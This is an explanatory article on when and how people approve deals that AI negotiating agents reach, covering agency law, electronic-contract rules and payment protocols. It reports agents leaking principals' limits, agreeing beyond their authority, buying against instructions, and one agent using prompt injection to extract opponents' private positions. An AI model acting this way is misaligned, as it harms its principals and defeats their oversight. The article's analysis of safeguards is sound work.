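# Human approval of deals negotiated by AI agents: when to review, what to disclose, and when approval is only a formality

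## How an AI agent negotiates a deal and where a person approves it

An AI negotiating agent is a program, today usually a large language model with some software around it, that bargains with another party for a person or an organisation. It reads and writes messages in ordinary language, makes and answers offers, and can accept terms if its instructions allow it. In many designs, the agent cannot accept terms itself and instead brings them to a person to approve or reject. Ratification, in the broad sense, is a person's approval of terms the agent has already negotiated. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, and separate legal rules determine whether an agent's acceptance binds anyone before the person approves.

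Large buyers were early users of AI negotiating agents. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, Walmart let a chatbot from the software company Pactum negotiate only smaller contracts with suppliers of equipment for its own use, not goods for its shelves. By Pactum's count, the chatbot closed a deal with 68% of those suppliers, at an average saving of 3%. Pactum now reports more than 2,500 such negotiations at the manufacturer Honeywell. Chatbots appeal to buyers more for their capacity than for their skill. According to a Procurement Magazine (2026) article friendly to Pactum, purchasing departments lack the staff to negotiate with most of their suppliers, while major contracts still call for human judgement.

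Individuals have begun to let AI agents negotiate smaller matters for them. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests negotiating agents on 18 such matters, including refunds, hospital bills, rent renewals and the sale of used goods.

Even companies that work closely with AI agents have not decided how much an agent should settle alone. Walmart (2025) was still weighing which actions agents may take by themselves and where human approval is still essential. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is considering how often a negotiating agent should consult its user, and has explored having the user sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. The information about Anthropic comes from 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese technology report that relays the *Financial Times*.

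### One bicycle, five stages

In an example with invented numbers, Marta has an AI agent negotiate the sale of her bicycle. She is the principal, the person the agent negotiates for and the deal will bind. The counterparty is the other side, either a human buyer or the buyer's own agent.

The sale begins with a mandate, the instructions and limits within which the agent may negotiate and agree. Marta's reservation value, the worst terms she would accept, is €150 for the bicycle. A buyer's reservation value is a maximum. The agent may close the sale at €200 or more without asking her. Offers from €150 up to €200 fall in the ask-first band, which means Marta might accept them but the agent needs her approval first. She also tells the agent that the buyer must collect the bicycle by Saturday, and that it must not reveal that she is moving abroad on Monday.

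Liu's test mandates follow the same structure. In one, Ethan has a hospital bill of $5,450. His agent may settle for $2,650 or less on its own, must ask him before agreeing to anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and may never go higher. It must also ask before showing the hospital his pay stubs, and it must not reveal an inheritance.

No mandate covers everything its author wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a trial in which employees sent agents to trade books for them, each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributed most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about the participants, and less to how the agents traded. People may also change what they want after giving the mandate. Liu had a simulated principal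 tighten the limit partway through 30% of the situations, and 13% of the agreements that agents reached after such a change met the old limit but not the new one.

Once it has its mandate, the agent bargains. Marta's agent opens at €240, the buyer's agent answers with €130, and after a few rounds the standing offer is €175. Throughout, Marta's agent knows her floor, which would help the buyer. Liu measured the effect of revealing the floor, using a scripted counterparty that offers exactly the floor once it learns the number. A simple rule-based agent captured on average 70% of the gain available to a faithful agent when it kept the floor secret, and none when one added sentence revealed it. This is a worst case, because language models playing the other side often fail to exploit such a disclosure.

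The quality of the agent also affects the deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in an office market. One seller's agent set an asking price of about $75 for a worn folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. In another run, with a smaller model acting for the seller, the same bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38.

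Marta's agent and the buyer have a tentative deal at €175 with collection on Friday, meaning that both sides have agreed to the terms, subject to a person's approval. If the buyer had offered €205, the agent would have closed the sale and Marta would have learned of it afterwards. At €175, the agent may wait only because it was instructed to, or software may block its acceptance until an approval arrives. Liu tested such a block on one model. Breaches of authority, meaning agreements in the ask-first band or disclosures of protected documents without the required approval, fell from 12% of episodes to 2%. The block did not improve confidentiality because it did not inspect the agent's messages. The agent revealed private facts or the limit in 54% of episodes without the block and 57% with it.

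The signer now approves or refuses the deal. Here the signer is Marta, and in a company it is usually an employee acting for the firm. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in a set of negotiation games, one of them a bicycle sale. A language model plays the user, whom the agent can consult over a private channel before and during the bargaining. Once the agent accepts the standing offer, the deal needs the user's consent. If the user refuses, the agents resume bargaining, and if the turns run out before they agree, both sides get nothing. The user never sees the messages between the two agents. Marta is in much the same position. She knows her own wishes better than the agent does, but she knows only what the agent reports about the negotiation.

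If she says yes, the buyer pays and takes the bicycle away. Undoing the sale after that is far more trouble than refusing it. In *Project Deal*, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no approval step between the intake interview and the party where people exchanged the goods. Anthropic said in a footnote that it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world. At the party, one man found that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. A price limit would not have prevented this, but he would have caught the mistake if he had seen the deal first.

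### A firm with a thousand contracts

Much of the difficulty with human approval comes from volume. Marta can study her one deal for as long as she likes, but a firm with many contracts cannot do that for each one. Suppose a firm's agent renegotiates 1,000 supplier contracts a year, of which 100 are large, averaging €200,000, and 900 are small, averaging €10,000. Two percent of the deals the agent brings back are bad, meaning that a signer who knew all the facts would refuse them. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, but Procurement Magazine describes the same pattern of a few major contracts and many neglected small ones.

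The large contracts total €20 million and the small ones €9 million, so a tenth of the deals account for about 69% of the money. The 20 bad deals a year may not be concentrated in the large contracts. If they are spread evenly across all deals, 2 are large and 18 are small. Someone who read every deal would review four or five each working day and come across a bad one about once a fortnight.

Firms usually cut this workload by setting a review threshold, a rule for which deals go to a signer. The threshold is often a sum of money. Pactum tells prospective customers, "Your team sets the strategy, the limits and the approvals." The right threshold depends on how much a review costs and how much the firm would lose on a bad deal.

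The 2% is not an estimate. Across the 17 models that Liu tested, 48% of agreements broke at least one duty to the principal, ranging from 18% to 96% by model. That figure doesn't indicate the firm's rate either, because Liu counts a leaked limit as a breach even when the final price is acceptable, and most of the scripted counterparties used some pressure or trick. The models were also open-weight (published for anyone to run), with their step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low. To find its own share of bad deals, a firm needs someone to look closely at a sample.

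### What the approval is for

People may require human approval for any of three reasons. They may want to catch errors, such as a misplaced decimal, a wrong delivery date, or a price below the floor. They may want to hold the agent to the principal's wishes, including those left out of the mandate. Or they may want a named person to accept the deal and take responsibility for it.

A single signature can achieve one of these and miss the others. The agent that bought the duplicate snowboard may have paid a fair price and followed its instructions, but the man didn't want the snowboard. A program could check all 1,000 contracts against the firm's price lists and catch every arithmetic error, but nobody would have taken responsibility for the contracts. A purchasing manager who signs forty contracts before lunch becomes responsible for each one, however little of it they have read, and the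 firm may gain nothing else. This makes an approval button tempting for whoever builds or sells the agent, because it shifts blame onto the user at almost no cost, whether or not it stops a bad deal.

The aims can also conflict. A manager who will take the blame for a bad deal, but never for turning down a good one, has a strong incentive to reject too many deals. In a firm, the signer's interests also differ somewhat from the principal's. For example, a manager with a savings target may welcome a cheap supplier that the factory's staff would rather avoid.

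Some failures don't show in the final terms. In one of Liu's transcripts, the best-scoring model in the test acted for a customer in a dispute over an internet bill. The provider offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but mentioned in the same message that it needed at least $145, and the provider paid $145. A customer who saw only the result would see a credit that beat the opening offer and met her minimum. She could hardly guess that the agent had revealed that minimum and given up the chance of a larger credit.

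*Project Deal* offers some indirect evidence that people would miss this. Its participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale, with 4 as the even point. Deals by the stronger model scored 4.05 and deals by the weaker one 4.06, although the stronger model got better prices both as buyer and as seller. Participants were rating small trades among colleagues after the fact, and a person deciding whether to sign with money at stake might look harder. But looking harder at the result may not be enough. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and 2024-era language models playing the same trading game in separate groups. In one version the models reached 62% of the best possible joint gain and the people 59%, but the models got there by making more generous offers, which other models mostly accepted.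 Although those models are now old, the result still shows that two agents can bring back equally good terms after bargaining in quite different ways.

The firm with 1,000 contracts has to decide which deals a person should see, given that the money is in 100 of them and most of the bad deals may be among the other 900. It also has to decide what the agent must disclose to that person. The test is whether a fact is material, meaning that it could change a reasonable signer's decision. A leaked limit may well be material even though it appears nowhere in the contract.

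The firm also needs a way to tell whether approvals are real. An approval is a rubber stamp if the signer would have given it whether the deal was good or bad, and it looks the same in the records as a careful approval. Two rates help separate them. The catch rate is the share of bad deals that a reviewer refuses, and the false rejection rate is the share of good deals that the reviewer refuses. A manager who approves everything scores zero on both, but still makes the right decision 98 times in 100 if 2% of deals are bad.

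## Ratification in law, and when an agent's agreement already binds

A signer can stop a bad deal only while no contract exists. Once the agent's "agreed" has bound the principal, refusing the deal is a breach of contract, even if the signer has good reasons. How many bad deals a review can stop therefore depends partly on whether the agent's message was already legally binding.

### Four kinds of approval

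Marta told her agent that it could sell the bicycle for €200 or more. She has therefore already approved a sale at €205, so if a buyer offers that much, the sale binds her as soon as the agent accepts.

At €175 the agent has to ask Marta. If it tells the buyer that the price looks fine but she must agree first, neither side has a contract yet. She can consent before the deal binds, or refuse and lose only the sale.

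Suppose instead that the agent ignores its instructions and writes "sold" at €175, and the buyer had no good reason to think the agent could decide this alone. Marta owes the buyer nothing. She can still accept the deal, and the sale then counts as if she had authorised it from the start. Lawyers use the word "ratification" only for this adoption of an unauthorised act.

Finally, the agent may agree to sell the bicycle at €205, as Marta allowed, and her phone then shows "Confirm your sale?" Tapping yes only confirms a sale that already binds her, so she would be breaking the deal if she tapped no.

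Consent, legal ratification and confirmation could all appear on Marta's phone as the same screen, with a price and two buttons. Unless the designer tells her, she can't tell whether "no" means declining a deal or breaking a contract.

### What a human agent can commit a principal to

Courts have long dealt with people who bargain for others and exceed their instructions. The standard US summary of the rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. It covers agents who are people or organisations.

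Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a human agent's agreement can bind the principal in two main ways. The first is actual authority. Agents have it if, when they act, they reasonably believe from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants them to act that way. For example, a friend whom Marta asks to get "about €200" may reasonably think that €195 will do, and Marta can't undo the sale by explaining later that she meant exactly €200.

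The second is apparent authority, which exists when the counterparty reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. If the agent has also named the principal, the contract is between the counterparty and the principal, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains.

Apparent authority makes a secret review threshold unsafe. For example, a firm writes to its suppliers that Dana, a human buyer, will agree their new terms. An internal rule requires her to get approval for anything above €50,000, but she agrees to a €60,000 order without asking, and the supplier has never heard of the rule. If buyers in Dana's position commonly close orders of that size, the contract probably binds the firm. The firm can take the matter up with Dana, who broke her duty to follow instructions, but it can't rely on the threshold against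 the supplier.

The supplier's belief must still be reasonable, and it must come from something the firm said or did. Dana's assurance that she can sign anything would not be enough. The supplier would also find it hard to claim it was misled if the order were for €5 million, or if the firm had sent it a purchasing policy that mentioned the threshold.

Private limits on an agent's authority fail in two related situations. The first is when an agent trades in its own name without revealing that it acts for a principal. The principal then can't rely on instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what an outsider who knew about the principal would reasonably have expected. The second is when a principal lowers a limit without telling outsiders, because ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. If a firm lowers its threshold from €100,000 to €50,000 on Monday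 and tells only its own staff, an €80,000 order on Tuesday may still bind it.

### Adopting an unauthorised deal

If the human agent had neither kind of authority, the principal can usually choose whether to take the deal. Sections 4.01 to 4.06 of the Restatement govern that choice.

The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes section 4.01, which defines ratification as affirming someone else's earlier act, so that the act takes effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. The principal may affirm the act in words or through conduct that reasonably implies consent. If a firm knows how an unauthorised order came about and still starts using the goods, it has probably ratified the order.

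Under section 4.02, ratification is retroactive, with exceptions. People who obtain it by misrepresentation can't benefit from it. A principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss can still hold the agent responsible. Ratification also can't take away rights that outsiders acquired before it. If a friend sells Marta's bicycle without authority on Monday and Marta sells it to a neighbour on Tuesday, she can't defeat the neighbour's purchase by ratifying Monday's sale on Wednesday.

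Section 4.03 limits ratification to acts by someone who was acting, or claimed to be acting, as the principal's agent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, applied this limit in a case about an unauthorised text-message advertisement. The plaintiff argued that five defendants had ratified the message, but the court held that they could not have, because the company that sent it was not their agent and did not claim to be.

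Section 4.04 requires that the principal existed when the agent acted and had legal capacity when ratifying. A company registered on Tuesday can't ratify a contract made on its behalf on Monday, though it can make a new one on the same terms.

Under section 4.05, ratification comes too late if the counterparty has already withdrawn, if a crucial deadline has passed, or if circumstances have changed so much that holding the counterparty to the deal would be unfair. In the last case, the counterparty may still choose to go ahead. A principal therefore can't wait to ratify an unauthorised deal until the market has moved in its favour.

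Section 4.06 is the most relevant to designing an approval screen. Under it, a ratification does not bind a principal who lacked knowledge of material facts and was unaware of lacking it. If a human agent reports the price correctly but omits a two-year exclusivity clause, and the principal ratifies believing the report is complete, the principal can later get out of the deal. Other American sources are similar. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". The California Civil Code's *Section 2314* lets a principal rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts. Consent must also refer to a particular act, so an open-ended "I approve whatever was agreed this month" is too vague.

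Section 4.06 protects signers who know too little only if they were unaware of the gap in their knowledge. It therefore protects someone deceived by a misleading summary far better than someone who didn't look. A manager who approves forty contracts without opening them knows that she has not read them, and a court may decide that she chose to take the risk.

According to Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, an old American treatise, a principal who ratified a contract without knowing the facts may avoid it, at least against people who have not relied on the ratification in good faith. A supplier who has started production because the signer approved the deal is therefore in a strong position.

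The largest limit on the knowledge rule is that it applies only to legal ratification. Most approval buttons are used before a deal binds, so a signer who approves is making the contract for the first time. Ordinary contract law then applies, and a signature generally binds people who didn't read what they signed. They may be able to avoid the contract if the counterparty deceived them or knew of their mistake. If the error was in their own agent's summary and the counterparty was innocent, they usually have to perform it. An uninformed approval can therefore bind the signer more firmly when the agent followed its instructions and waited than when it acted without authority.

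### Software is not a legal agent

All these rules assume that the agent is a person or an organisation. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, does not count machines and computer programs as agents, even when they serve as intermediaries. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives one reason: legal agency rests on an agreement in which the agent accepts the principal's control, and software does not agree to anything.

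Deborah DeMott, who drafted the Restatement (Third) as its sole Reporter, took the same position on AI in a 2026 article. In her view, an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and is not the legal agent of either, however independently it operates. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) endorses this view.

This should not reassure a firm. If the AI agent is a tool, its messages are the firm's messages, much as a letter is the firm's whichever printer produced it. Dana's employer could argue that Dana had no authority, but a firm whose software wrote "agreed" may have no separate agent to blame. A court could ask only how a reasonable supplier would read the message, in which case the secret threshold matters even less than it did with Dana.

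Legal ratification also seldom applies under the tool view, since section 4.03 covers only an actor who is, or claims to be, an agent. If the software's message bound nobody, the signer's later approval would more naturally count as a new offer or acceptance, taking effect from then on.

A court might instead apply apparent authority by analogy, treating the AI agent as if it were Dana. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes it as uncertain how agency doctrines will adapt to such systems, and proposes a chain of authority that counterparties could verify. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act on a system, but not under what legal authority it acted. An agent's software permission to message a supplier therefore shows very little about whether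 the message commits the firm.

Recent decisions also hold the people and companies behind the software responsible. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong information it gave a passenger. According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), the Ninth Circuit has held that whoever directs an AI agent to enter a password-protected website is responsible for the access. Neither decision settles when an agent's agreement forms a contract, but both make it hard for a firm to disown what its software did.

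### Laws on electronic contracts

Legislators dealt with automated contracts well before language models could negotiate. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is law in 49 US states. Under section 14 (reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*), the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

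Section 14 rules out the defence that no human approved the deal, but it does not make every automated exchange a contract. A court still has to find an offer and an acceptance, and if the messages made the deal conditional on a person's approval, there was no final acceptance. UETA also offers some relief for mistakes, but mainly to individuals who make an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and get no chance to correct it. It does little for a firm whose own agent made the mistake.

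In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can turn into statutes. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. Article 5 has much the same effect as section 14 of UETA. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose act it is when a system sends an acceptance. If they have not agreed on one, the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Courts may look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected outcome alone is not a reason to deny that the act was the user's.

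Article 8, which countries may leave out, provides a narrow exception. The counterparty can't rely on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A deal to pay €20,000 for a €200 pump might meet both conditions. If the agent agrees to a normal price that exceeds the user's secret threshold, the deal would probably meet neither. The supplier has no way of noticing the problem, and the user would struggle to call the event unforeseeable, because agents in Liu's tests sometimes overstepped their authority.

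A model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. The Commonwealth has produced its own model law to help member states adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL texts, as Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports.

The European Law Institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, has proposed model rules that would give consumers more protection when they use digital assistants to make contracts. Its members adopted the rules in April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), but the rules have no legal force unless legislators enact them. They cover purchases from businesses, so Marta's sale to another private person would fall outside them.

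The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the two provisions that bear most on approval. Article 6 requires suppliers of digital assistants to preserve the consumer's control through confirmation or objection, or to let the consumer opt out entirely. With confirmation, the assistant waits for the consumer's approval. With objection, it goes ahead unless the consumer intervenes, so a consumer who never looks at her phone buys everything the assistant chooses. Article 22 limits when an assistant's act counts as the consumer's if the assistant has departed from what one could reasonably expect of it.

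Article 22 shifts some of the risk of a malfunctioning assistant to the business on the other side. At the same event, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this is fair to traders, and whether rules that treat assistants as tools really avoid agency law when they share so many of its features. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the legal certainty the rules offer but warned that some of them may go too far and hold back innovation. The case for such protection is weaker between two businesses bargaining at arm's length, since the firm that deploys an agent chooses its limits and can tell the supplier about them.

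### "Agreed", and an hour later "no"

Suppose a firm's AI agent is buying pumps, and any order above €50,000 needs the purchasing manager's approval. The supplier doesn't know about this limit. The firm has told the supplier that the agent will settle prices and quantities, and the last six orders, all smaller, went ahead on the agent's agreement alone. At two o'clock the agent writes, "Agreed, 300 pumps at €200 each," which comes to €60,000. The supplier's lorry leaves at half past two, and at three the manager refuses the deal.

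She is probably too late to refuse. If a court treats the agent like Dana, apparent authority binds the firm, because the firm's introduction and six earlier orders gave the supplier good reason to rely on the agent. If a court treats the agent as a tool, the firm itself sent the acceptance. UETA removes the objection that no person had reviewed it, and UNCITRAL's Article 7 would attribute it to the firm. Either way, the contract dates from two o'clock, and refusing quickly doesn't help because businesses generally have no right to change their minds after accepting. The lorry mainly affects how much the supplier has lost.

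The shipment matters more if there was no contract. If the firm had told the supplier in January that only the manager could approve orders above €50,000, the supplier could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority. It might still recover something through estoppel, a rule that protects people who justifiably change their position because of a belief that someone else created or failed to correct. If the manager saw the dispatch notice at 2.35 and kept quiet until three, the supplier could try to argue that she should have warned it. But it would have trouble showing that its reliance was justified, because it had read the January notice.

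If the facts are the same but the agent's message at two o'clock reads, "We have agreed terms, subject to approval. There is no contract until our purchasing manager confirms in writing," the supplier has no acceptance to point to and no reasonable ground for believing that it has one. If it sends the lorry anyway, it does so at its own risk, and the manager's refusal at three leaves it without a contract. The firm must let the supplier collect the pumps. If it installs them instead, its conduct may amount to acceptance. Laws that recognise automated contracts do not override such wording. UNCITRAL's guide preserves other grounds for denying that an act has legal effect, including a contractual requirement of human involvement.

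The wording also lets the firm keep its threshold secret. The agent can make every deal subject to approval, and the firm's software can confirm small orders automatically, as long as the wording allows either the software or the manager to confirm. The supplier then knows that the firm still has to confirm the deal, but not at what sum a person gets involved.

The words "subject to approval" leave less to argue about when followed by a sentence beginning "There is no contract until". Without that sentence, a court might read them as a promise to put the deal to the manager in good faith, or as a binding contract with a condition attached. In some legal systems, a party can also have to pay for breaking off negotiations unfairly, even where no contract exists.

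The firm's behaviour can also undo the protection. If the supplier has shipped before approval ten times, and the firm has accepted and paid every time, the supplier may reasonably conclude that the approval requirement no longer matters. A careless message from the agent can have the same effect. Even if the software blocks the formal "accept" command, the agent can still write "all good, please ship today" in the chat, and a court may read that as an acceptance or as a waiver of the condition. A firm would do better to have its software attach the approval wording to every offer and check the agent's messages for language that contradicts it.

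Standard clauses may make this easier. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a project with UNCITRAL to write terms that parties can use directly. The project is due to run until March 2027.

By keeping its freedom to refuse, the firm risks losing the deal. Until the manager confirms, the supplier can sell the pumps to someone else, unless it has promised to hold its offer open.

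## Approving each deal, approving limits in advance, or reviewing afterwards

A person can approve limits before the agent starts bargaining, approve each tentative deal before it becomes binding, or review finished deals and cancel the ones she doesn't want. The timing determines how much she knows when she consents and what she loses by refusing.

### Before the bargaining, before the deal binds, or after

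A purchasing manager who approves each deal sees the actual terms. If the agent agreed "subject to approval", she can refuse and lose only the deal. She can catch a wrong delivery date, or a purchase that followed the instructions but nobody wants, like the duplicate snowboard in *Project Deal*.

But she sees only the result of the bargaining. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes an MIT study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One high-performing agent got its opponents to reveal their private negotiating positions by using prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that another agent reads. A signer could not detect this from the terms of the deal, just as she could not detect a leaked limit.

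A manager who approves limits in advance decides what she wants before she knows what deal the agent will get. She can change the limits until the agent accepts an offer, and after that the deal usually binds the firm. The advantage is that software can check every deal against the limits, so a tired reviewer can't let a €51,000 order past a €50,000 cap. But the software checks only the limits she thought to include. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000 has approved a budget, not each choice the agent makes within it. The protocol is a new open standard that records the terms an agent accepts before a purchase and stops riskier choices until a person approves them.

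Anthropic's coding tool has a Plan Mode that falls between approving each action and approving limits in advance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users sometimes tune out repeated permission requests when a task takes dozens of actions. In Plan Mode, the agent instead shows its whole plan at the start. The user can edit the plan before approving it and can still step in later. A negotiating agent could likewise show its opening offer, planned concessions and walk-away point. The manager would then know more than if she had only set a price cap, but she still wouldn't know how the supplier will respond.

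Reviewing deals afterwards can give a person the most information, because no counterparty is waiting for her answer. She can read the agent's messages and find that it leaked one of her limits. She can also compare forty deals and notice that the agent accepted a longer notice period in thirty of them, which is hard to see when deals arrive one at a time.

A user's right to cancel a deal after reviewing it depends on the law and the contract. In the European Union, a consumer can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days, but not tickets for a concert on a fixed date. Concert tickets are a common example of what an agent might buy while its user is away, so the right is missing in one of the cases where it would help most. Businesses have to negotiate a right to cancel. If a supplier gives a firm five days to cancel, not responding within that time counts as approval.

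Google now combines limits set in advance with review afterwards. Users of Gemini, its AI assistant, can set a hard spending cap and get receipts for what it buys, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a new page that lists these purchases. The list may help a user spot something she didn't want, but it doesn't ensure that she can get a refund.

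### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

Limits do little good if only the agent has access to them. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer ships the shirt because it sees the general permission the user gave the agent weeks earlier to use her account, while the instruction not to buy never left the agent provider's systems. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes a similar problem for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

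The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, sends the user's limits along with the payment. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, Google released the current version, 0.2, on 28 April 2026 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. Gemini uses AP2 for its purchases.

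AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses "mandate" for a digitally signed record. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either kind is "open" while it contains only the buyer's conditions, and "closed" when it refers to one finished purchase. An open mandate is therefore close to a mandate in the ordinary sense, while a closed one is an approval of a single deal. Older descriptions use the names from Google's first version, which were intent, cart and payment mandates.

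With the buyer present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the finished checkout, including the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software must run. AP2's designers don't allow a language model here, because they treat the agent itself as a possible attacker.
3. The buyer reads the details and confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short code computed from its text. If anyone changes a single character of the checkout, the hash no longer matches.
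4. The company that holds the buyer's card details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for the payment.
5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the current cart and starts the payment. Signed receipts go back to the agent.

With the buyer absent, she signs conditions instead of a finished purchase:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy and drafts the open mandates. In an example from the documentation, the conditions are one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, from one named shop, for at most $200.
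2. The buyer approves these conditions on the trusted surface and leaves. The mandates include the agent's own cryptographic key, which prevents other programs from using them. In the example they expire after an hour.
3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs the checkout. The agent then signs the closed mandates itself.
4. The merchant checks the shop and the items against the buyer's conditions. The company with the card details checks the amount and the payee.
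5. If everything matches, the sale goes ahead. If a condition is unresolved, either company can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the finished purchase herself, as AP2's *Flow Examples* explains.

AP2 is designed to limit the damage from prompt injection, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent it. A manipulated agent may choose the worst product that the conditions allow, but it can't exceed the cap or pay a shop that isn't on the list, provided the companies do their checks. In a dispute, the signed records can also show what the buyer and each company saw, but AP2 leaves it to others to decide who bears the loss.

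Other companies have comparable schemes. Mastercard worked with Google on one called Verifiable Intent, according to PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, and a FIDO working group is drawing on both it and AP2. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, lets an agent sign its requests so that a merchant can tell it from an unknown bot. The signature mainly identifies the agent and gives less evidence of what the user approved. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It gives the merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry time.

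These schemes don't yet form a single system. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International were working to make theirs compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for comment. It would let payment companies register and look up what a consumer authorised, before, during and after a transaction (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). The same article cites a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products but only 37% would let it authorise a payment, which may explain why the companies care.

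### Tying a signature to exact terms

European banks have had to tie each approval to a particular payment since September 2019. Under Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a customer must see the amount and the payee before confirming an online payment. Her confirmation produces an authentication code that works only for that amount and payee. Payment companies call this dynamic linking.

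Suppose the purchasing manager approves a payment of €60,000 to the pump supplier. If a manipulated agent then raises the amount to €65,000 or redirects the money to another account holder, the code fails. But if the supplier cuts the order from 300 pumps to 250 for the same total price, the code still works, because the rule covers only the payment. AP2's hash would detect the change because it covers the whole checkout, including the quantity.

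The European rule also depends on the payer knowing the amount when she confirms it. A buyer who signs a $200 cap and leaves doesn't yet know the final amount. In AP2's buyer-absent mode, the agent therefore signs the exact checkout. The buyer has signed only her conditions, without seeing the rest of the checkout.

A firm could use the same method for contracts by having its software store a hash of the text the manager approved and refuse to sign any other text. The supplier then couldn't add a clause between approval and signature. The hash can prove which text the manager approved, but not that she read it. Even correcting a typo would require another approval, and frequent requests would encourage her to approve without reading.

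### What business systems do

PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone all use AI negotiators that reach binding deals with suppliers. Much less is public about when a person at these companies has to approve a deal. Press reports say Walmart restricts its chatbot to smaller contracts, but they don't give the cutoff. Pactum, a vendor, says its product lets a customer's own team set the limits and approvals, which would be true whether the customer reviewed every deal or none. A staff too small to negotiate all these contracts is unlikely to read each result closely, so most human approval probably comes in advance, through the limits.

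Software for negotiating contract wording often works from a playbook, a list of the clauses a firm prefers and the alternatives it will accept. A playbook has one advantage over a price cap, because it covers clauses as well as money. The firm consents to the playbook's terms in advance, then to the particular deal when it signs. In November 2023, the legal-software company Luminance demonstrated its program negotiating a non-disclosure agreement with another copy of itself, leaving people only to sign. Because the demonstration was staged, it doesn't show how closely a buyer's own employees would read an agreement before signing.

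The best example of an approval step with published details comes from IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for online advertising. Its *Approval & Human-in-the-Loop* documents an agent that handles offers for a publisher's advertising space. When a buyer's agent sends a proposal, the seller's AI agents recommend accepting, rejecting or countering it. If the approval step is on, the software saves the state of the negotiation, tells the buyer's agent that approval is pending, and waits.

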